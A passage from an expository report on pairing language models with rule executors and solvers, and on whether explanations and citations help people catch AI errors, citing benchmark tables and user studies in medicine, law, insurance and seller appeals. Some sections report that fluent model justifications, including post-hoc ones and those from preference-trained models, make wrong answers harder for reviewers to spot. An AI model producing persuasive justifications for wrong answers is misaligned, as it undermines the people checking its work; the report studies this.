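| Single model | 68.77 | 83.17 | 77.60 |
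| Model with guideline retrieval | 51.68 | 76.00 | 76.95 |
| MedAgents, a panel of model "specialists" | 69.36 | 77.15 | 73.72 |
| MedDEx | 69.70 | 96.29 | 80.74 |

The executor raised agreement with the guideline's conclusion by 13 points, and by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The path score, which measures the recorded route to the conclusion, rose by only three points. The gain was under one point on MedGUIDE, where the program often leaves several permitted options and the model has to pick one. MedAgents did about as well as MedDEx on MedGUIDE but made 20.7 model calls per question, compared with 2.0 for MedDEx.

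Retrieval alone did worse than no retrieval on all three measures. Lu and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the passages most similar to a patient's description don't always contain the branch that decides the case, as with ClinicBot's missing threshold for diabetes.

Another experiment isolates the step of applying the rules. Each method received the same patient facts and the correct cancer stage, and had to assign each lung cancer patient to one of nine treatment scenarios. The figures are the percentages of cases in which the method chose the scenario implied by the treating clinician's plan.

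| Who chose the scenario | All patients | Patients with metastatic disease |
|---|---|---|
| Model, given a list of the scenarios | 38.3 | 4.9 |
| Model, also given the guideline's entry rules | 59.5 | 49.1 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3 | 52.1 |
| The same, with nine worked examples | 35.4 | 11.0 |
| The same, with a vote among five answers | 36.1 | 12.5 |
| Model, with constrained decoding and no reasoning | 12.0 | 0.0 |
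| Rule executor | 79.9 | 86.8 |

Giving the model the written rules helped a lot, but more reasoning didn't close the remaining gap with the executor, and the worked examples made the results worse. With step-by-step reasoning, the model chose the right broad group of scenarios in 94.2% of cases, the same rate as the executor, but it made mistakes on the finer distinctions within a group.

The executor's 79.9% isn't its error rate in applying the guideline, because a clinician may have had good reason to depart from the guideline, and the keyword program that inferred each scenario from the clinician's plan could have made mistakes.

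A similar result appears outside medicine with RLIE, a method in which a language model proposes rules and the system learns a weight for each. The learned rules worked better in a fixed combiner than in a model's prompt.

### Errors in reading the record

An executor can't correct a fact that the model misread, which matters a great deal in lung cancer staging. A stage has three parts: T for the size and local spread of the tumour, N for the lymph nodes and M for distant spread. On its own, Qwen3-8B gave the exact stage for 2.3% of patients from Chinese records and 3.4% from English versions of the same records. When the model only extracted the findings and a program calculated the stage, accuracy rose to 30.3% and 31.9%.

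That is a large improvement, but more than two-thirds of the stages are still wrong. The program follows published staging rules, so most of the remaining errors probably come from reading the record, although coding mistakes or disputable reference answers could also account for some.

Reading errors add up because all three parts have to be right. With Qwen2.5-7B, the system got T right for 52.5% of patients, N for 70.8% and M for 67.4%, but all three for only 26.9%. If the errors were independent, the figure would be almost the same, at about 25% (0.525 × 0.708 × 0.674). On the same assumption, the system would need about 96.5% accuracy on each part to get 90% of stages right. To apply an insurance rule with twenty conditions, it would need to read each condition far more accurately than that, unless most of them didn't affect the case.

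When the model's own stage replaced the calculated one, exact staging fell by 18.8 points, but agreement with the clinician's final plan fell by only 1.3, presumably because many staging differences don't change the treatment. Some differences do change it, as MedDEx's rules show. One rule assigns patients whose cancer has reached the lymph nodes in the centre of the chest to the "potentially resectable" scenario, and the last rule assigns every remaining patient without metastases to "resectable". If the model misses those nodes in a patient with a small tumour, the program applies the last rule and classifies the patient as "resectable", with nothing in its output to show the error.

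The results also depend on the form in which the program receives facts from the model. Lu and colleagues gave the same executor progressively worse inputs. Its output matched the clinician's scenario in 67.0% of cases when the input contained separate values for each condition and a calculated stage, but in only 24.7% when it contained a free-text description of the patient and a stage predicted by the model. Adding a rule program to an existing pipeline may therefore achieve little if the pipeline passes it free text.

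All the models in these experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model would probably read records better, but it might also apply written rules better, so we can't tell from these results how much an executor would add to a leading model.

### Nested exceptions and a moving target

*Confidently Wrong* tests larger models. Its authors work for Aethis, which develops the rule engine they evaluate. They wrote 225 cases about two requirements for British citizenship, an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented construction insurance policy. The engine's perfect score is true by construction, because the reference answers come from its own encoded rules. The score confirms that the engine runs its rules consistently, but it is no evidence that those rules are a correct reading of any law.

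The results for language models are more informative. Many rules have the form "A is required, unless B applies, unless C cancels B, and D overrides everything". As a formula, this is

requirement met = A OR (B AND NOT C) OR D

In the spacecraft law, condition A is 500 flight hours and a licence, B is being at least 60, C is an orbital mission and D is 1,000 flight hours. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails A and B but meets D, so she qualifies. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant every time. It got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right and wrongly rejected a qualified applicant in the other seven. When the researchers repeated those seven cases ten times each, it was wrong all 70 times, so taking a majority vote over repeated answers wouldn't have helped.

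The researchers then told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. False rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now accepted 20 applicants who didn't qualify, including one who was an hour short of the required flight time. Overall accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. They tested only one such prompt, and GPT-5.4 got just one fewer of the 68 cases right with it, so a different prompt might work. Still, the result shows why a developer who tests a fix only on the cases that prompted it can make a system worse.

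Most of the original failures disappeared when the researchers repeated the test in April 2026. Given the same prompts, a model with the same name, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 67 of the 68 cases correctly. GPT-5.4 missed none of the 58 construction cases, after missing two in March. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 60 spacecraft cases correctly, down from 62, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers also withdrew an earlier claim about GPT-5.4's reasoning settings that they couldn't reproduce, and corrected another model's score from 27% to 64% after finding a fault in their test software.

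These changes weaken the case that language models can't handle nested exceptions. All the leading models tested also scored 100% on the two citizenship requirements, which come from the same Act that Sergot and colleagues encoded. But the changes give another reason to use a rule executor, which behaves differently only when somebody edits its rules. An insurer that tested a rented model in March couldn't have relied on the results in April, even though the model's name was the same. The benefit is smaller in a system that reads documents, because the model that extracts the facts can still change without notice.

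### Tests on other people's questions

Aethis also tested its engine on nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the engine applied the encoded rule. Aethis compared this setup with three models that answered the questions directly. The percentages below combine the paper's results for each task.

| Tasks | Cases | Sonnet 4.6 with engine | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
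|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that Aethis selected | 99 | 97.0 | 75.8 | 88.9 | 89.9 |
| Six drawn at random | 850 | 94.6 | 93.6 | 93.1 | 59.5 |
| All nine | 949 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 62.7 |

Over all nine tasks, the engine was significantly more accurate than each model. On the three tasks that Aethis selected because they have several conditions to combine, the engine led Sonnet 4.6 by 21 points and Opus 4.7 by 8, but the developers had seen those test cases while refining their instructions. On the six random tasks, the engine led Sonnet 4.6 by about 1 point and Opus 4.7 by about 1.5, and neither difference was statistically significant. Most of these six tasks require a single judgment about a clause or a post, so the engine has little to combine.

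GPT-5.4's low score is mainly due to the standard LegalBench prompt. On one of the random tasks, it answered "yes" to nearly every question. Removing the worked examples from the prompt raised its accuracy on that task from 53.9% to 92.9%, compared with 97.4% for the engine.

One of the selected tasks is to decide whether evidence is hearsay, which US federal courts generally don't admit. Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, had tested a similar method on the same task. In simplified form, their rule is

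hearsay = statement AND made out of court AND introduced to prove what it asserts

A model first picks out the statement, the claim it makes and the disputed issue. It then judges each condition, and a solver combines the judgments. The designers also list opposites, such as "in court" and "out of court", so that the model has to choose between them instead of saying yes to every question. The F1 score of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 0.714 with only a few worked examples to 0.929 with this method. The smaller o3-mini rose from 0.74 to 0.867.

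The solver may explain only part of the improvement. It joins three conditions with AND, which a capable model can do unaided, so much of the gain may come from asking separate questions with clear definitions. The Aethis tests are consistent with this. On hearsay, the engine raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 76.6% to 90.4%, while Opus 4.7, which was more accurate without the engine, improved only from 83.0% to 86.2%.

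### Criminal charges and incomplete evidence

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4L, a system that applies a solver to Chinese criminal law. One copy of GPT-5.2 argues for the prosecution and another for the defence, and each extracts facts and proposes articles of the criminal code. The solver discards articles that don't fit the facts. A third copy, acting as judge, drafts the verdict and sentence.

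| System | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 70.71 | 81.05 | 75.53 |
| L4L | 81.03 | 77.05 | 78.99 |
| L4L without the solver | – | – | 61.01 |

These scores are for articles that define particular crimes. Precision is the share of proposed articles that are right, and recall is the share of right articles that the system proposes. The solver removed many wrong charges but also some right ones. The last row makes the solver look more valuable than it is. Without the solver, the pipeline did much worse than GPT-5.2 alone, so the 18-point drop measures how much the other parts depend on the solver. The whole system scored about 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.2 alone.

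The published example appears to contain a reading error. According to the case summary, the defendant handed over 10 grams of MDMA, but the two opposed readers, one for the prosecution and one for the defence, both extracted a figure of 6 grams. This may be an editing slip, and it doesn't affect the result, because the relevant threshold is 20 grams. The solver's proof that the amount is not more than 20 grams is correct, but it uses the figure that contradicts the summary.

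L4L tests the clauses of an article from the harshest to the mildest and applies the first one that is "satisfiable", meaning that the known facts don't rule it out. If the weight of the drugs in a case were missing and had no default value, the known facts wouldn't rule out the harshest clause, so the program would select it. Chen and colleagues give every field a default, which avoids this, but a defendant's sentence could then depend on a value nobody observed.

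*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a medical advice system that handles incomplete evidence more carefully. Each condition has one of four values: established, contradicted, both (when the evidence conflicts) or unknown. A program combines these values to find the guidelines that apply. If an unknown condition could change the result, a language model judges it from the quoted evidence, and the program runs again. If the judgment fails a validity check, the condition goes back to unknown.

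The program's records also help in repairing the system. The researchers examined cases where the formal matching had failed, traced each failure to a cause such as a missing concept or a wrongly encoded condition, and wrote a local correction. On HealthBench Professional, a test built from clinicians' conversations with chatbots, VerClin scored 74.38 out of 100, compared with 69.89 for GPT-5.2 with the five most relevant guideline passages. Removing the corrections lowered VerClin's score by 4.76 points, and removing the model's judgments on unknown conditions lowered it by 8.65.

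Fan and colleagues derived the corrections from failures on the same benchmarks they used to report scores. They acknowledge that the scores show how well the system fits those benchmarks, not how well it performs on new cases. On another test, VerClin and ordinary retrieval both scored 90.52%. The executor also has a narrower role than in MedDEx. It selects guidelines, but other models can reject its selections, and GPT-5.2 writes the final advice without any check that the advice follows the guidelines.

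### Translating free reasoning into logic

The systems above set the list of conditions before the model reads the case. In VeryTrace, LogicTrack and Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, the model instead reasons in ordinary prose, and a later step translates that prose into a formal language for a program to check.

Such a checker could catch Trace A, the refusal that leaves out the insurer's waiver. Translated into logic, the trace contains one fact, on time = false, and one conclusion, pay = false. The solver looks for a situation in which the encoded policy and that fact are true but the conclusion is false. It finds one in which the policy covers the damage and the insurer has excused the delay, so the refusal doesn't follow from the reasons given. The solver can detect this because the encoded rule contains the exception, even though the trace omits it.

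The result depends on the translation. If the translator assumes that a waiver nobody mentions doesn't exist, it adds excused = false, and the solver accepts Trace A as valid. The opposite mistake can make a sound argument fail. Free prose is easier to mistranslate than a fixed form because it can state the same condition in many ways, or only imply it. Even if the translator got only 3% of statements wrong, independently of one another, about a quarter of ten-statement drafts would contain a mistake.

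The measured errors in reading fixed fields suggest that translating sentences into formulas can also go wrong. MedDEx's stage calculator received the right lymph node information for perhaps seven patients in ten, even though the model had been given the exact findings to look for. Those were small models reading long medical records, so the rate won't apply to every translator. But a developer who reports that a solver "proved" an answer should also report how often human reviewers found that the formula matched the original sentence.

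Translating each statement several times and stopping when the versions differ would catch some mistakes, but it would miss those the translator makes every time, just as the nine self-checks described earlier often missed the same wrong answers.

### Wrong encodings

A mistake in an encoded rule can be as small as a misplaced bracket. Compare the correct formula for the cellar policy with a faulty version:

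- Correct: pay = covered AND (on time OR excused)
- Faulty: pay = (covered AND on time) OR excused

With the faulty version, the insurer's letter alone is enough for payment, so the system pays for the groundwater damage. Three true-or-false conditions have eight combinations, and the formulas disagree on only two of them, both involving uncovered damage and a letter excusing a delay. The faulty version would pass every test in a set that left out this unusual pairing.

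*Confidently Wrong* states that its engine guarantees correct application of the encoded rules, but not that the system found all the relevant law or that a model encoded it faithfully. Aethis relies mainly on test cases written by subject experts to catch bad encodings. An immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship cases, but no insurance professional checked the construction cases. Chen and colleagues test their encoded statutes on past judgments and repair the formula when the results differ too much. This can expose mistakes, but it could also fit the encoded law to how courts happened to decide those cases.

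An encoding error affects every case that reaches the faulty branch, while a language model may get some of those cases right. But the encoding error is easier to find and correct. An auditor can read the formula, list the combinations of conditions that lead to payment and show them to a lawyer. Once somebody moves the bracket, every later claim gets the corrected rule, whereas no comparable repair exists for a model that sometimes misreads a clause. The insurer can also rerun old claims to see whom the error affected.

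### What a program can't decide

Suppose Clause 3 excused late claims whenever the delay was "reasonable", with no letter required. The formula would hardly change:

pay = covered AND (on time OR reasonable)

The program can combine "reasonable" with the other conditions, but something else has to determine whether that condition is met. The hearsay task has the same difficulty. In one case, a man smiled and nodded when a police officer asked whether he had punched someone. The model had to judge whether a nod counts as a statement, and the solver accepted that judgment without checking it.

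An insurer could remove the vagueness by defining the term, for example by accepting any delay caused by a hospital stay of at least seven days. It would then treat claimants consistently, and they could predict the result. But someone who spent six days in hospital and then had to arrange a funeral would lose, although most people would call that delay reasonable. Drafters often choose a vague word so that a decision-maker can respond to circumstances the drafters didn't foresee, so a program that replaces the word with a number changes the rule. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't fully capture deliberately ambiguous provisions.

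The alternative is to leave the vague condition in words and have a model or a person judge it. VerClin does this for conditions that don't fit its formal vocabulary. It scored 8.65 points lower without model judgments, which suggests that such judgments can be worth keeping. A model can consider the whole story and compare it with earlier cases, but in this kind of judgment a plausible reason can hide the real one, as with the two hospital patients in the discussion of faithfulness. When the result matters to somebody, a person has further advantages, because she can ask the claimant what happened and the insurer can hold her responsible for the answer.

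The executor can at least limit how often anyone has to judge whether a delay was "reasonable". It can use the earlier calculation for decision-critical evidence to check whether that judgment could change the result. For the flooded cellar it couldn't, so nobody needs to consider the delay. For a burst pipe it could, so the executor can pass the question to a claims handler along with the evidence about the delay.

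## Do people who read the trace catch more errors?

A claims handler who receives a draft and its trace is the last verifier before release. Designers often defend traceable output by arguing that a professional can follow the trace and catch the system's mistakes. This argument holds only if readers reject more wrong drafts with the trace than without it.

### Trust, agreement and correct verdicts

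Trust is how reliable a reader believes the system is, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Agreement, or reliance, is how often the reader accepts the system's answer. Neither measures whether she was right to accept it, so we need her recall and specificity, as we would for any other verifier.

Suppose a handler reviews 100 drafts, 90 of which are right, and sees only the decisions. She then reviews a similar batch with well-written traces.

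| | Decision only | Decision and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted | 72 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Agreement with the system | 76% | 96% |
| Correct verdicts | 78% | 90% |
| Wrong drafts caught | 60% | 20% |

The handler now catches two wrong drafts instead of six, even though the traces seem to have helped her give more correct verdicts overall. She could have scored the same 90% by accepting every draft unread.

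### Explanations, passages or the whole document

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found something similar. They asked 162 members of the US public to check answers that a model had extracted from news articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One placed a Scottish study in Alberta. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of supporting material. The last column below is calculated from the acceptance and accuracy figures, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

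| Material | Seconds per answer | Trust in the answers (1–7) | Answers accepted (%) | Correct verdicts (%) | Wrong answers caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 4.1 | 71.5 | 85.7 | 74 |
| Three retrieved passages | 33.0 | 4.3 | 64.7 | 83.1 | 81 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 5.4 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 40 |

Participants who read explanations were the fastest and trusted the answers most, but they missed about six in ten errors. Overall accuracy still didn't differ significantly between the groups, because those with explanations also accepted about 98% of the right answers.

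The researchers told a model to justify each answer after the fact, whether it was right or wrong, although the model sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway. They told participants that each explanation was a check by a different AI. The result is therefore a warning about justifications presented as verification. A report from a verifier that was free to disagree might have worked better.

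Participants who used the passages took less time and seemed to catch as many errors, but they also rejected more correct answers (about 16%, compared with 9% for the full article). The passages may work less well for rule-based decisions. When an answer was a list or a summary, participants with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They also seemed more accurate than those with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. The search program chose passages by the words they shared with the question and answer, so for Trace A, the refusal for lateness, it could easily miss the waiver.

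### When sources help and explanations don't

In a preregistered experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) asked 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population. Each question came with an answer from an imaginary AI system called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong. The researchers randomly varied whether an answer included a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

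| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers (%) | Agreed with wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Without explanations, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants rated the justifications for wrong and right answers about equally, at 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7.

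Compared with showing neither sources nor an explanation, showing sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, but showing both reduced it by only 1.3 points. This is discouraging for evidence chains, which normally contain both.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and participants clicked on one in only about a quarter of the cases where sources were available. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Even they accepted most of the wrong answers, although the sources were generally accurate.

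Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said "yes" but gave population figures that put its share at about half. The contradictions arose naturally in answers to only three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions. If the effect is real, a system that removes contradictions before release without correcting the answer could make its errors harder to catch.

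### Measuring whether a justification helps

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for how well a justification lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater first judges the answer alone, then judges it with the justification. The score averages the rater's success across four groups:

v_bal = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Each v is the share of correct verdicts with the justification in one group:

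- v₁: wrong answers that looked right on their own
- v₂: wrong answers that looked wrong on their own
- v₃: right answers that looked wrong on their own
- v₄: right answers that looked right on their own

A rater who accepts everything scores 0 in the first two groups and 1 in the others, so v_bal is 0.5 however accurate the model is. This avoids the problem in the claims handler example, where accepting every draft looked like good checking.

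Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. In a group this size, that difference is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

For the larger experiments, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as raters, whose verdicts agreed moderately with the students' (a kappa of about 0.5). They tried several ways of producing better justifications.

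| Method | Change in v_bal |
|---|---|
| Training a model further after its initial training | Little consistent change, while accuracy rose by as much as 56 points |
| Using a more accurate model | Usually a lower score |
| Rewriting in a numbered, formal or simpler style | −0.080 to +0.030 in mathematics, −0.014 to +0.043 on factual questions |
| Adding doubt where the model was least confident | Usually less than +0.02 |
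| Comparing the justification with the model's other attempts and pointing out disagreements | +0.024 to +0.083 in mathematics, −0.069 to +0.036 on factual questions |
| Marking claims that a stronger model had fact-checked and questioned | +0.026 to +0.086 on factual questions |

The last two methods succeeded, each in its own field, because they gave the rater new information. Changing only the presentation had no reliable effect. Training on human preferences may even make errors harder to spot. In the first group, raters caught 60.2% of one model's wrong answers on a set of school mathematics problems after this training, down from 71.7% before it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes justifications for wrong answers more fluent.

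The fact-checking method works more like a verifier's report than a better explanation, since the rater can simply follow the stronger model's marks. Wrong marks would mislead the rater. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test any of the rewritten justifications on people.

### What happens with doctors

Like volunteers and students, professionals follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

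Testing whether written reasons protect doctors from wrong advice requires comparing advice with and without them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, either unaided or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation was correct.

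| GPT-4's output | Model's own accuracy (%) | Radiologists followed it when right (%) | Radiologists followed it when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75 | 81–90 | 25–31 |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 91–94 | 30 |
| Five possible diagnoses, with short justifications | 65 (first on the list) | 75–88 | 63–80 |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. This is the best evidence here that explanations help professionals. The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Most of the 7.2-point advantage seems to have come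 from radiologists accepting right diagnoses more often, and from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned.

Another analysis kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. The reasoning showed no significant benefit there, although this selection removed the cases where the formats differed most. Still, step-by-step reasoning didn't noticeably increase doctors' agreement with errors, whereas explanations did increase lay readers' agreement. The lists of five diagnoses did much worse, perhaps because a list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering anything else.

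*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested output closer to an evidence chain. Forty-six physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. They then saw a model's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers (a 51% recovery rate) and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones (a 4.4% harm rate).

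The average doesn't show what happened when the physician was right and the model was wrong. In those cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 out of 25 times when no passage seemed to support the model, but only 8 out of 23 times when at least one did. They had to rate every passage before making a final decision, so they hadn't overlooked the evidence. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it doesn't establish the answer.

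The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. Because no group saw the answer alone, we can't tell how much of the accuracy gain came from the citations.

Other studies of doctors offer little evidence that explanations protect against bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, even with visual explanations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect of its biased answers on them, but the estimates are extremely imprecise.

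There is less evidence from outside medicine. Nava, which developed a source-citing chatbot for benefits caseworkers, describes a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers. The trial measured how AI-generated answers affected their accuracy, not whether citations helped them catch errors.

### When checking is cheaper than deciding

A trace can still help if checking it takes less work than deciding the case from scratch. Zhu and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together because they rarely let people verify the answer. The prime-number certificate described earlier is the ideal exception. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) use the same idea in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* to explain the results of Kim and colleagues. They argue that sources make an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may only make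 it feel complete.

A simple calculation shows how a trace can encourage or discourage checking. Let q be the handler's estimate of the chance that a draft is wrong, r the chance that her check would catch the error, L the loss if a wrong draft gets through, and C the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

q × r × L > C

Suppose q is 10%, r is 70% and L is worth 200 minutes of her time. She should then be willing to spend up to 14 minutes on a check, so if reading the policy takes 10 minutes, she reads it. A fluent explanation might lower her estimate of q to 3% without making the draft any more accurate. The check would then seem worth only 4.2 minutes, and she would skip it. If the trace let her check the draft just as well in three minutes, she would still do it.

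Exact quotations lower C because the handler doesn't have to search for the words, though a quotation may support only part of the claim. A link that opens the policy at the quoted clause also shows the surrounding text. Clause 2 alone supports Trace A, but a handler who sees it on the page would probably notice the exception in Clause 3, directly below. The link wouldn't help if the exception were thirty pages away, or if she didn't open it, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants didn't open theirs. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened enough of the supporting material, so their results show how well passages work when people look at them. Displaying the clause and its neighbours beside the claim may be safer than relying on the handler to click.

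Neither feature makes a distant missing exception much easier to find. For that, the trace needs to list the required conditions, like VeriDx's disease profiles, and mark any that nobody has settled as unresolved. A handler who saw "written excuse: unresolved" in Trace A would know to look for the letter. None of these experiments tested such a label, but Blanchard and colleagues' review gives some indirect support. A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice, whereas descriptions of where a system tends to fail improved error detection in three kinds of task. However, a false "satisfied" label could stop the handler from looking, as false all-clears did with the model verifiers in Liu and Gao's experiment.

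Asking the handler to decide before she sees the trace isn't enough on its own. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study decided first, and still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support the model. The researchers suggest testing designs that require an explicit check before anyone changes an answer, and running experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of its citations separately. An insurer could run a similar test by planting wrong drafts among a handler's ordinary cases, including some like Trace A with accurate citations and a missing exception. If handlers who saw the full trace caught no more of the wrong drafts than handlers who saw only the decision and the file, the insurer couldn't count the trace as a safeguard against that kind of error.

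## How have these systems performed in use?

Evidence about systems in daily use comes mainly from operators reporting on their own systems and from independent auditors. Operators have real cases and internal records, but they choose the measure and decide which results to publish. Auditors write their own questions and decide what counts as an error, but they usually see only the finished answers.

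### Appeals from blocked sellers

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system for appeals from sellers penalised by an online marketplace. In each case, a junior reviewer has rejected the appeal and a senior reviewer looks at it again. The system tries to reach the same decision as the senior reviewer. Two of the three authors work at Amazon.

The system first searches past cases for similar rejections and collects the checks used to resolve them, such as comparing an invoice with a supplier register. It then looks in the new file for evidence of each check. If a critical check has no evidence, the system requests more information instead of deciding. The trace is a list of checks, each linked to a document or marked as lacking evidence.

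Before launch, Du and colleagues compared the system with simpler methods. Every method that used a language model used Claude Sonnet 4.0. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Agreement with the senior reviewer (%) | Cases that would give this figure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decision in similar past cases | 37.0 | 10 of 27 |
| Model given similar past cases | 63.0 | 17 of 27 |
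| Model alone | 70.8 | 17 of 24 |
| Model alone, allowed to ask for more information | 87.5 | 21 of 24 |
| Full system | 95.8 | 23 of 24 |

Du and colleagues describe a test set of 27 cases, but no whole number out of 27 gives 70.8%, 87.5% or 95.8%. The methods may therefore have been tested on slightly different sets of cases. If the full system was scored on 24 cases, it beat the model that could ask for more information by only two cases.

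The scoring also favours systems that can request more information. Such a request counts as agreement if the senior reviewer relied on a check that the file couldn't support. The plain model had to approve or reject, so it couldn't earn that credit, which may explain part of its lower score.

The system went live on January 17, 2026. Over its first 136 cases it agreed with the senior reviewer 132 times, or 97.1%. The abstract gives 96.3%, which would be 131 cases. The published precision and recall figures imply these results:

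| Senior reviewer's decision | Cases | System agreed | System disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstate the seller | 48 | 47 | 1 (rejected the appeal) |
| Reject the appeal | 87 | 84 | 3 (asked for more information) |
| Ask for more information | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is a strong result, since always upholding the junior reviewer would have produced only 64% agreement. Du and colleagues stress that the system never reinstated a seller whom the senior reviewer kept blocked. However, it made only 47 reinstatements, so the long-run rate of such errors could still be as high as about 6%.

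They attribute the disagreements to cases where the human used internal tools that the system couldn't reach, and where the system rightly asked for more information. This fits three of the four. In the fourth, the system apparently rejected a seller whom the senior reviewer reinstated, which is the kind of error a blocked seller would care about most.

### Why agreement isn't correctness

"Agreement" here means matching one senior reviewer's decision, so a case counts as a success even if the reviewer and the system both misapply the policy in the same way. Suppose there are only two possible decisions, the reviewers are right in 90% of cases, and the system agrees with them in 97%. The system could then be right in anywhere from 87% to 93% of cases, depending on who is right when they disagree.

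One of Du and colleagues' cases shows how hard it can be to tell what the rules require. A customer received food that had expired three months earlier, and reviewers first rejected the seller's case under a zero-tolerance policy on food safety. The seller supplied purchase orders, stock records and a warehouse inspection over three appeal stages and 107 days, and the marketplace reversed its decision. The reviewers treated the sale as an isolated incident, one defect in 4,523 transactions. That may well be fair, but the food had still expired, so the reversal was correct only if the written policy allows such an exception. A system can match the reviewers' decision without anyone establishing whether it does.

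Past decisions may also be inconsistent. Du and colleagues report that the marketplace has several overlapping procedures, which junior reviewers interpret differently. The researchers hope to derive a common standard from senior reviewers' corrections. This could make decisions more uniform, but it would also make the senior reviewers' habits, including any mistakes they share, part of the standard.

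Du and colleagues don't say whether senior reviewers saw the system's answer before deciding. If they did, some of the agreement may come from the system influencing them.

Comparing individual checks gives more information about the trace. In cases where the senior reviewer reinstated the seller, 81% of the checks the system recommended matched one the reviewer had recorded, compared with 74% in the other cases. These figures do not measure how many of the reviewer's checks the system left out.

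### A customer-service system and its logs

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a financial platform's customer-service system. A search finds help articles, and a program adds the rules whose conditions are met by permitted fields in the customer's records. The model uses these articles and rules to choose what to do, while ordinary code limits how many questions it may ask and controls the handover to a human.

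After launch, the company reviewed 1,508 conversations from this system and the same number from its older one, which only searched the help articles. Reviewers judged 89.52% of the new system's conversations correct, compared with 79.00% for the old one. The two sets of customers came through different entry points, so one group may have had easier questions. The paper therefore calls the comparison descriptive. The two systems also differ in several ways, so the gain can't be credited to the rules.

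The part of the system closest to rule-constrained generation has no published score. The company hasn't yet comprehensively measured how often the right rules were triggered or whether they covered the cases that needed them. Its reviewers also judge answers against the company's own help articles, so an answer that follows an outdated article can still pass.

The paper gives better evidence that stored records help developers. In an early test on 309 queries, the search placed the right article among its top 50 results 97% of the time, but the ranking program put it first only 56% of the time. Replacing the language model changed final accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the developers retrained the ranking program instead of looking for a larger model.

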